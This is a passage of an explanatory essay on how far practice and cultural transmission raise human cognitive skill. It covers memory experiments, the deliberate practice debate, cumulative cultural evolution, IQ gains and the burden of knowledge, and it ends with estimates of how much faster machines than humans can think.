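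Predictions of how far practice can take someone depend on the choice of curve. Under the power law as written above, people keep getting faster forever, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Under an exponential curve, someone who halves the gap to their fastest possible time every 100 trials has made 99.9 percent of the possible gain after 1,000. But both formulas describe a person's speed as they repeat the same task, and neither predicts how good a new method might be. Someone who finds a better method can start on a new curve with a lower minimum time.

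### The student who remembered 80 digits

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson followed one person through several such changes of method in an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to know whether and how practice could increase digit span, the longest list of random digits that a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Most people manage about seven. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that their subject, Steve Faloon, was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

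Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, call him SF. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for more than two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second and SF repeated them. If he was right, the next list was one digit longer, and if he was wrong it was one digit shorter. After each trial he described what he had been thinking. In over 250 hours his average span rose from 7 digits to about 80, four times the longest span in the earlier literature. (A shorter article in *Science*, which Faloon co-wrote, gives a figure of 79.)

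At first SF repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his digit span jumped by four standard deviations (a measure of his usual variation). He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for groups that could not be times because the seconds would exceed 59. For example, he remembered 893 as a very old man of 89.3. After a hundred sessions, he could code about 95 percent of what he heard in these ways.

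Chase and Ericsson tested whether the codes were responsible. When they gave SF lists that contained no running times, he fell almost back to his original level at first, then recovered part of the loss during the session by turning impossible times into possible ones, so that 564 became 6:04. When they gave him lists made up only of running times, his span rose by 27 percent, from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

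The codes alone could not have taken SF to 80 digits. If he could hold seven items and each was a group of four digits, his limit would have been 28. In practice he could keep only three or four groups in order, and he got stuck at about 18 digits. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes how he got past this. Before each list, he decided how to divide it, for example into several groups of four digits followed by several groups of three. When he could no longer keep the groups in order, he arranged them into larger groups, and later added another level above those. At recall he worked through this arrangement from top to bottom. Another subject spent about a hundred hours inventing elaborate codes based on dates and times of day, but never planned how to arrange them. She levelled off at about 18 digits and eventually quit.

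SF's short-term memory seems to have stayed the same throughout. His codes almost never covered more than four digits, and he never kept more than four groups together at one level. In one test he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, which should wipe out anything he was repeating to himself. He forgot little except the last few digits, because the rest was already in long-term memory. By the end of the study he could recall over 90 percent of the digits from a whole session.

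A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one because it matches something already in long-term memory. The textbook chapter *Working Memory* gives an example from 1954, when the psychologist Sidney Smith learned to turn each set of four binary digits into one ordinary number, so that 0010 became 2. Because he could remember about ten ordinary numbers in a row, this raised his span for binary digits from 10 to about 40. Chess masters use chunks too. After looking at a board for five seconds, they can reproduce nearly a whole position of 32 pieces, while a novice can place three or four.

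Chase and Ericsson concluded that, with a suitable method, there was "seemingly no limit" to memory skill. They based this bold conclusion on one student whose span was still rising, but later performers have well exceeded his span. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* examines Feng Wang, who won the World Memory Championship by recalling 300 digits read at one per second and recalled 200 in the laboratory.

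These records also complicate the comparison between people and machines. Before this experiment, the highest human digit span was about 20, but hardly anyone had practised the task seriously. The best human score at a task may therefore depend on how many people have practised it, and it can be far below what people could achieve.

### Deliberate practice

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Roemer (1993) set out a theory of expertise in general based on deliberate practice, which is structured activity designed to improve performance. A pianist is doing deliberate practice when working through a difficult passage with a teacher, but not when playing old favourites for friends. *Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) argues that expert performance comes mainly from acquired skills and physical changes from training, and that people overrate innate ability. Elite performers usually start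 supervised practice very young and keep practising for many hours a day for more than a decade.

According to the theory, practice can raise a person's skill enormously, and differences in practice account for most of the differences in skill between people. SF's results support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because he was one person.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of earlier studies to test the claim about differences between people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice*, 88 studies met the paper's criteria, which included measuring both accumulated practice and performance. The studies covered more than 11,000 people. Macnamara and colleagues then calculated how much of the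 variance in performance was associated with differences in practice. Variance measures how widely people's results are spread. If practice explained all of it, knowing how much each person had practised would be enough to predict their performance exactly.

The table gives the shares as first published; Macnamara and colleagues later corrected them slightly. The last column converts each share into the chance that the more practised of two randomly chosen people also performs better, assuming that practice and performance both follow a bell curve. If practice and performance were unrelated, the chance would be 50 percent.

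| Field | Variance explained by deliberate practice | Chance that the more practised person is better |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 67% |
| Music | 21% | 65% |
| Sports | 18% | 64% |
| Education | 4% | 56% |
| Professions | under 1% | under 53% |

Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reports that practice accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in performance between people, averaged across all fields. This seriously weakens the claim that practice accounts for most of those differences. The figure for professions is especially low, though it is hard to measure how good a manager or a programmer is, and few people in ordinary jobs record their practice.

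People have to estimate how much they practised years ago, and their errors make the link between practice and performance look weaker than it is in every field. Macnamara (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, accepts that this is part of the reason practice leaves so much variance unexplained. She also cites a reanalysis of chess and music studies by David Hambrick and colleagues, in which practice accounted for about a third of the differences in performance after correcting for such errors. That is more than in the table, but it still leaves two thirds to other causes. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some chess players had reached master level after about 3,000 hours of deliberate practice, while others had put in more than 23,000.

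Ericsson (2016) replied that the meta-analysis of sports had left out some of the strongest evidence. Two of the omitted estimates came from comparisons of elite athletes at different levels, and showed correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 between performance and the amount of individual training with a coach. These correlations would mean that practice explained 76 and 85 percent of the variance in performance. He also objected that 9 of the 52 results in the analysis were not pure measures of practice.

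Ericsson has a point about the impure measures, since counting other activities could hide the effect of deliberate practice. The two high correlations are weaker evidence. The statistics he gives for the first imply a sample of only about thirty athletes, and comparing two groups of different standing tends to produce a higher correlation than comparing all athletes would. Coaches may also give more individual attention to athletes who are already doing well.

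Later work has not settled the matter. In 2019 Ericsson and Kyle Harwell repeated the 2014 analysis with a stricter definition of deliberate practice, and found that it explained considerably more of the variance. The same year Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated a well-known study of violinists from Ericsson's 1993 paper. The least accomplished players had again practised less than the others, but the best players had not practised more than the good ones. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald question whether the theory can be tested, because they think its supporters have changed the definition of deliberate practice over time.

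These findings are compatible with practice having a large effect on the person who does it. If everyone in a chess club had practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill between them, yet without it none of them could play well. But the meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that anyone who practises enough can reach the top. Some bodies, for example, are unsuited to ballet. Ackerman (2013) cites orthopaedic findings that the rotation of a dancer's hips is largely genetic and probably fixed by about age eleven, and that trying to force it can injure the knees. People's brains may also differ in ways that practice cannot change.

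### How far skills carry over

After three months of practice with digits, SF tried the same task with consonants. His span was about six, which is normal. He had nothing like running times for letters, so two of his main advantages, his codes and his speed in finding them, were useless.

Skill at one task may not carry over to another task that uses the same material. In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues studied Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of π. He was very good at learning digits at his own pace, but his digit span was ordinary. Similarly, chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random, because the patterns they have learned are no longer there.

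Many researchers hoped that practice could improve working memory itself, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Working memory contributes to reasoning, so a general improvement might make people better at many things. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that adults did better on reasoning tests after training on the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of items and respond whenever one matches the item a set number of places earlier.

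Later reviews have mostly found little evidence that cognitive training improves skills unlike those practised. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the available trials of working-memory training. People got better at tasks that resembled the training, but their reasoning, reading and arithmetic did not convincingly improve compared with people who had done some other activity. That comparison is important because people who believe they are training their minds may try harder on the final test. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including music and video games. After they adjusted for such expectations and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on skills unlike those trained was about zero.

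Schooling may be an exception. Each extra year of education seems to raise people's scores on intelligence tests by a few points, though researchers disagree about whether it improves a general ability or particular skills that the tests use. Reading and arithmetic are narrow skills in the sense that practising them doesn't enlarge working memory, but they are valuable because so many other tasks depend on them.

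Practice at one skill helps little with unrelated ones, so a person needs a lot of practice to become skilled at many things. An excellent chess player who wants to excel at law has to start again, with little help from chess.

### The limits of one lifetime

Concentrated practice is tiring, and even professional musicians seldom manage more than about four hours of it a day. A person who practiced four hours a day, 300 days a year, for fifty years would accumulate 60,000 hours. Anderson (1982) estimates that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn reasonably well, so one person could become competent at no more than about 600 such skills in that time. If mastering other fields takes as long as mastering chess took Gobet and Campitelli's players, a person could master between two and twenty fields in 60,000 hours.

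Skills can fade when people stop practising. Chase and Ericsson describe a 1925 experiment in which kindergarten children practised remembering digits for 78 days and raised their average span from 4.3 to 6.4. Within five months the gain had disappeared. Adults usually keep well-practised skills longer, but they too become slower and less reliable when they stop. They therefore have to spend some of their time maintaining the skills they already have, and the more skills they learn, the more they have to maintain.

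People's skills die with them, but they can pass on their methods, which can save the next person a great deal of time. Chase and Ericsson taught SF's system to a second long-distance runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where SF had been at the same stage. He still had to do the 75 hours of practice himself, but he did not have to think of using running times or work out how to arrange them.

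## How have human skills grown across generations?

Chase and Ericsson passed SF's method on to one more runner. Most human skills have passed through many generations of pupils who made small changes and became teachers themselves. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. It is the main reason people today can do so much that equally clever people ten thousand years ago could not.

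### How a skill improves as people copy it

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich described this process in a mathematical model. Imagine *N* people who make fishing nets. In each generation, all the learners try to copy the best net maker. Copying is difficult, so most of them end up worse than she was. A few end up better, perhaps through a lucky mistake, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average level of skill, *z*, changes in each generation by

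Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how much learners' results vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. Copying errors lower the group's average skill, but choosing the best teacher raises it, and the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains 0.5. The break-even point is a little over 600 people.

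Because of the logarithm, each extra person helps less than the one before. Growing from 100 people to 1,000 adds 2.3 units per generation, but the next 2.3 units take another 9,000 people. Better teaching reduces α, and for the group of 1,000, lowering α from 7 to 4.7 would help as much as growing to 10,000.

Few real learners can study with the most skilled person alive, and many learn mainly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model allows for this. If learners copy the most skilled person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill rises or falls at a tenth of the speed, but the break-even point stays the same. If they copy only their parents, skill does not accumulate.

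People can improve a technique in this way without understanding it. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants tried to make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a ramp by moving a weight in or out on each spoke. The researchers arranged people in 14 chains of five, and each person had a few trials before passing some results to the next. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's answers to questions about why some wheels were faster did not improve.

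Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend this account to invention in general. They compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons, and argue that inventions come from the whole network more than from a few geniuses. In their view, the rate of invention depends on how many people share ideas, how accurately they copy one another and how much their ideas vary. Many new ideas combine existing ones, which would explain why several people often have the same idea at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, had both read Thomas Malthus on population. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

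The techniques people already have also affect which new ones they can find. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a similar effect in chimpanzees. Researchers gave chimpanzees logs with honey inside, and those from communities that already used sticks for dipping made sticks to reach it. Chimpanzees from communities that didn't dip with sticks failed to get the honey, and they ignored or threw away a stick even when the researchers had already put it in the log's hole.

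The comparison with a brain does not fully explain the role of individuals. Thousands of people had read Malthus, but only two worked out natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich answer that individual ability matters but comes largely from the ideas and teaching a person has had access to. They acknowledge that much of their evidence about the sources of invention consists of selected examples, and that nobody has checked a random sample.

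### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can test the effect of group size more directly. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video that showed how to make a tool, then played 15 rounds of a computer game in which they drew either an arrowhead or a fishing net. The net was harder to make but could earn more. Between rounds, each student could see the group's members ranked by score and look at how one other member had made a tool. By the end, larger groups were more likely to have kept both tools and improved them.

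*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) responded by estimating how often groups would lose the net by chance alone. It gave a probability of 0.8 that a single isolated person would be making only arrowheads in the last round. If group members behave independently, the probability that all *n* of them have given up the net is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. The table compares this probability with the results.

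| Group size | Groups | Groups making only arrowheads at the end | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3% |

The results are close to what chance predicts. Members of larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Large groups therefore kept the harder skill mostly because they had more members who might keep it. Derex regards this as support for the theory, since Henrich's model also relies on large groups being more likely to include someone skilled. The results are weaker evidence that belonging to a large group makes each person more skilled.

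Muthukrishna and colleagues found a larger effect with an image-editing task. Over ten laboratory generations, skill rose steadily among people who could learn from five predecessors, but not among those who could learn from only one. In another experiment, which started with trained experts, skill declined faster and further when each learner had fewer people to copy.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Most of their 543 students were in chains of eight generations. Each student in a chain looked at the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built their own. With one predecessor, flights became 1.21 metres longer over the eight generations. With two or four, there was no reliable change, even though the larger sets had more variety and started with better planes.

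The likely reason is that these students had to study every plane in turn, whereas those in the earlier experiments could go straight to the best performer. Students who saw more planes copied each one less accurately, and Fay and colleagues suspect that they had too much to remember. More people may therefore help only if learners can tell whose work is best and ignore the rest. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue in *What makes us smart* (2023) that political, legal and scientific institutions can make groups wiser by shaping how they process information.

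Fay and colleagues also had some students build eight planes each without seeing anyone else's. Their flights improved by 1.38 metres, so one person with eight attempts did about as well as a chain of eight people with one attempt each. The comparison is rough because the people working alone had much more practice. But it suggests that a chain of learners gains little over one persistent person on a task simple enough to master in an afternoon. A chain should have a greater advantage on tasks that take longer than a lifetime to work out.

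### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In 1971 the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the technology of its Aboriginal people then slowly declined until Europeans arrived. Henrich developed his model to explain the decline Jones described. In the model, isolation left Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, so over many generations they lost their hardest skills and used simpler ones instead.

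*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the decline in Tasmanian skills and the explanation that copying errors caused it. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. They were easy to make: a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If copying errors had caused the loss, the harder skills should have been lost first.

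Vaesen and colleagues also question the model's assumptions. A group that loses its best net makers can practise more, trade for what it lacks or accept smaller catches. They identified eight studies of real societies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Even those two results could be due to larger societies having more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than someone who also farms, which would improve tools whether or not copying was accurate.

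Henrich and colleagues reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census does not measure. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. They also argue that hunter-gatherers do update what their parents taught them when they see somebody doing better. They leave the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and say their argument depends little on it, because they also have experiments and other cases. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), answer that they never denied population size could matter, and were criticising archaeologists who use it to explain the past.

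The evidence about bone points makes Tasmania a poor example of the theory. The point about shared information is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count how many people exchanged ideas thousands of years ago. Farming societies fit the theory better. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a later review and simulation, notes that the link may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

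### What place-value numerals did for arithmetic

Some inherited techniques make other skills much easier. Medieval Europeans wrote numbers in Roman numerals, which are awkward to calculate with. To multiply 47 by 36 directly, someone could multiply each of the seven symbols in XXXXVII by each of the five in XXXVI and add up the 35 results. In practice, people who had to calculate moved counters between lines for ones, tens and hundreds on a counting board, which worked well but took training.

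Indian mathematicians were using numerals with place value and a zero by the seventh century, and Europeans learned of them from Arabic works. In this system the position of a digit shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. A child who knows the multiplication table can find 47 × 36 from four small products:

47 × 6 = 282  
47 × 30 = 1,410  
282 + 1,410 = 1,692

In written arithmetic, the same steps work for numbers of any length. The steps also stay on the page, so a teacher can find the mistake in a wrong answer, whereas a counting board shows only the latest position of the counters.

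It took centuries for most people to benefit. In 1662 Samuel Pepys, who had a Cambridge degree and a senior job in naval administration, hired a ship's mate to teach him arithmetic. He was 29, and he started with the multiplication table. English schools now test nearly all children on that table at the age of eight or nine. Children learn it earlier than Pepys did because they have a notation that is easy to learn and teachers who know a good order for teaching it, not because they are cleverer.

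The new numerals did much less for the people who calculated fastest. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an expert with a Japanese abacus beat an American soldier with an electric calculating machine in four of five rounds. Place value mainly reduced how much practice ordinary people needed. It was also the basis for further techniques, including decimal fractions and much of written algebra. A tool can therefore raise average skill greatly while leaving the best performance at the original task almost unchanged.

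### Rising scores on intelligence tests

Intelligence tests measure changes in cognitive skills more generally. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Because people keep getting more questions right, test makers have to adjust the scoring from time to time to keep the average at 100. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s.

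In 2014 Lisa Trahan and colleagues combined 285 studies and estimated that IQ scores rose 2.3 points a decade, or 2.9 on modern versions of the main tests. The next year Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek published a larger meta-analysis of nearly four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. They found that scores on full tests rose 2.8 points a decade. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose fastest, at 4.1 points, while scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose 2.1. The gains had slowed in recent decades.

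Researchers have proposed many causes, including better nutrition, less disease, smaller families and greater familiarity with tests. There is good evidence that schooling contributes. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, where each additional year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points. They also cite a study of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia. Older children scored much higher than younger ones in villages with schools, but age made almost no difference in villages without them. The villages may have differed in other ways, but this pattern is hard to explain if the tests measure an ability that develops by itself as a child grows.

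More recently, scores have fallen in some countries. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that scores on the tests Norway gives young men before military service rose among men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell among those born up to 1991. Both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers born in different years. Because brothers have the same parents, these trends cannot be explained by a change in which families have children, such as parents with lower scores having larger families. Something in the brothers' environment must have changed, though the researchers did not identify what. Possible causes include changes in what schools teach, less reading and a growing mismatch between the test and what young people learn.

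Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon studied adults in the United States who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning and completing patterns but rose for mentally rotating shapes. The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed over that time.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean greater general ability. At three points a decade, the average person of a century ago would have scored about 70 by today's standards, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, but half the population of the 1920s was clearly not intellectually disabled. The gains were also uneven. Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only about two on arithmetic and on general knowledge. A rise in general ability should have raised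 most of the scores together.

Some tests predict a person's results on the rest of an IQ test better than others do, and researchers usually treat those tests as the best measures of general ability. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found that score gains across generations tended to be somewhat smaller on these tests, with a correlation of −0.38 between how well a test predicts the other results and how much its scores rose.

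Flynn thought that people had learned to think in more abstract categories. A child in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A child today says that both are mammals, which is the answer that scores points on the test. Muthukrishna and Henrich likewise treat IQ as a measure of how much useful technique people have absorbed from their culture. On this view the gains are real but specific, like SF's gains with digits. They are more useful than his because modern schools and jobs require a lot of abstract classification.

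### The rising cost of new ideas

Inherited knowledge makes further discoveries possible, but it may also make them harder to achieve. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

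Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They found that by 2014 this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and some areas of medicine, and across the United States economy they found that it had halved about every 13 years. Computation per dollar has nevertheless kept growing for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. Industry sustained that growth partly by hiring many more researchers.

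How bad this looks depends on how one measures progress. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. The next doubling adds three million times as many transistors as the first did, with only 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher accounts for far more added transistors. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth because economists measure growth in living standards that way. For cognitive skill, the right measure depends on whether the result improves with each additional transistor or with each additional percent.

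In their 2025 paper *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues challenged this conclusion. They followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. They saw little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting, however, had fallen. This weakens the claim that researchers in general are running out of ideas. But firms can change how readily they file patents, and patent counts don't explain why sustaining Moore's law came to need so many more people.

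One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones, another economist, called this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he found that American inventors were getting their first patents later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams. He later estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by the end. They did not make up for the delay by producing more in later life. Universities demanding more qualifications might partly explain the longer training, but would not by itself explain the larger teams. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi found that the average number of authors on a scientific paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years.

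Better teaching can offset some of this burden. Only a few mathematicians once knew calculus, but many seventeen-year-olds now learn it at school. Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest that societies adapt to growing knowledge through longer education, more teaching and greater specialisation. However, a longer education leaves fewer years for research, and specialists have to spend more time explaining things to one another.

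### Teaching time and the speed of language

People have achieved all of this with brains that have hardly changed. Fossil skulls suggest that human brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago and their present shape by about 35,000 years ago. Smaller genetic changes may have continued since then, but numeracy spread within a few centuries and test scores rose within decades, too fast for natural selection to explain. A group of minds can therefore become far more capable without better hardware if its members find better methods and pass them on.

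Human skills pass slowly from one generation to the next because each person has to learn them from scratch. Thirteen years of school at 900 hours a year come to just under 12,000 hours across all subjects. People can't copy a skill from one brain to another the way engineers can copy a trained model. A teacher has to describe or demonstrate the skill, and the learner has to reconstruct it through practice.

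Language limits how quickly they can do this. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that their speakers all convey information at roughly the same rate, about 39 bits per second. People tend to speak faster in languages that carry less information per syllable. Reading is somewhat quicker than listening, but someone who read 240 words a minute for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would finish only about 17,000 long books in fifty years. A large national library has more than ten million books. So no one can learn more than a tiny part of what people have written down. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the data used to train the most capable AI systems are also a product of human cultural evolution.

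Groups get round the limit on individual learning by dividing up the work, but their members then have to communicate. Ten specialists form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Organisations reduce this burden with managers, manuals and standard parts, which let people use one another's work without understanding it in detail. An engineer can put a chip in a circuit after reading a few pages about its inputs and outputs. But when a problem requires combining several specialists' knowledge, somebody still has to spend months or years learning enough of each field to see how they fit together.

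## How much faster than a person can a machine think?

People take years to learn a specialist field partly because all human brains work at about the same speed. A machine's speed depends on its hardware, which engineers can improve. Estimates of how much faster a machine can think than a person range from a few times to ten million times. The largest estimates compare the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer, and the smaller ones compare their output.

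### Neurons and processors

The best-known ratio comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while the clock of a modern processor ticks about two billion times a second (2 GHz), ten million times as often. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at no more than 120 metres a second. Processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times as fast. Richard Ngo's version of the comparison makes electronics about four million times as fast.

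These ratios are a poor guide to the speed of thought, because the brain makes up for slow parts by using nearly a hundred billion of them at once. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single AI chip does only about twice as much computation as a brain. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make some allowance for this difference. They write that even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing neuron, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They don't offer the thousand as a prediction, and nobody knows the right number.

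Another way to compare the two is to count serial steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred of them, and perhaps only a few dozen. A language model also works in steps, passing each token through a stack of layers that each need the previous layer's results. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers. A model of that depth that writes 100 tokens a second gets through 12,600 layers a second, about a hundred times the brain's number of steps. The comparison is loose, since a layer and a round of neural firing do different amounts of work, but it reduces the machine's advantage from ten million times to something like a hundred. The processor's clock ticks about 160,000 times for every layer, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

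Some tasks can use the full speed of the hardware. A processor can add a million numbers in about a millisecond, while a person adding one a second would need 278 hours. An agent can get nearly all of this benefit by writing a short program to do the sum, but a person can also get it by using a spreadsheet.

Faster signals also allow a larger mind. Bostrom considers how big a system could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. With signals travelling at the speed they do in axons, the system would have to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could occupy about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the human brain more tightly than signal speed does, keeping it to little more than a litre. Size alone does not guarantee intelligence, since a sperm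 whale's brain is about five times as large as a person's.

A machine cannot make full use of both advantages at once. If it ran its steps a million times faster, a signal would have to make the same round trip in 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels only three metres. Sotala (2012) suggests in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that extra parallel hardware might work more like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things together without making it quicker.

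### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure human thought by its results and estimate its speed at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish about a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup>). If the first player took a few seconds to choose one of those possibilities, she was thinking at 10 bits a second or less.

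Typing gives a more careful estimate. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly than an advanced typist. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, which would be about 4 bits a second.

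Zheng and Meister collect similar estimates for other activities, including some that hardly involve the muscles. For example, people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect the cube before they start turning it, so the two stages can be timed separately.

| Activity | Measurement | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
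| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | normal reading | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | half-second glimpses | 30 to 50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is a typical value rather than a constant. Laboratory estimates tend to be lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts people's capacity to select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits a second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people pointing with a mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits a second.

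Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 bits a second for speech is higher partly because they assumed that a listener predicts each syllable only from the one before. A listener who uses the whole sentence and her knowledge of the subject predicts syllables more accurately, so each one carries less information. At one bit per character, speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second.

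The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would make the rate vastly higher. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture requires about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints that each have ten possible positions and are recorded ten times a second. This overestimates the information in posture because it treats all positions as equally likely and independent, although a knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago and moves together with the hip. Treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely overestimates the information in typing for the same reason. Sauerbrei may well be right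 about the body, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and those are the tasks that matter for cognitive skill.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube also has to steady her grip and correct the movement by touch, but the estimate counts only the choice of face. A short remark between old friends may carry few bits but convey a great deal, because it draws on what they both know. Jiang considers it an open question whether people have a much faster internal stream of plans and ideas that never reaches their behaviour.

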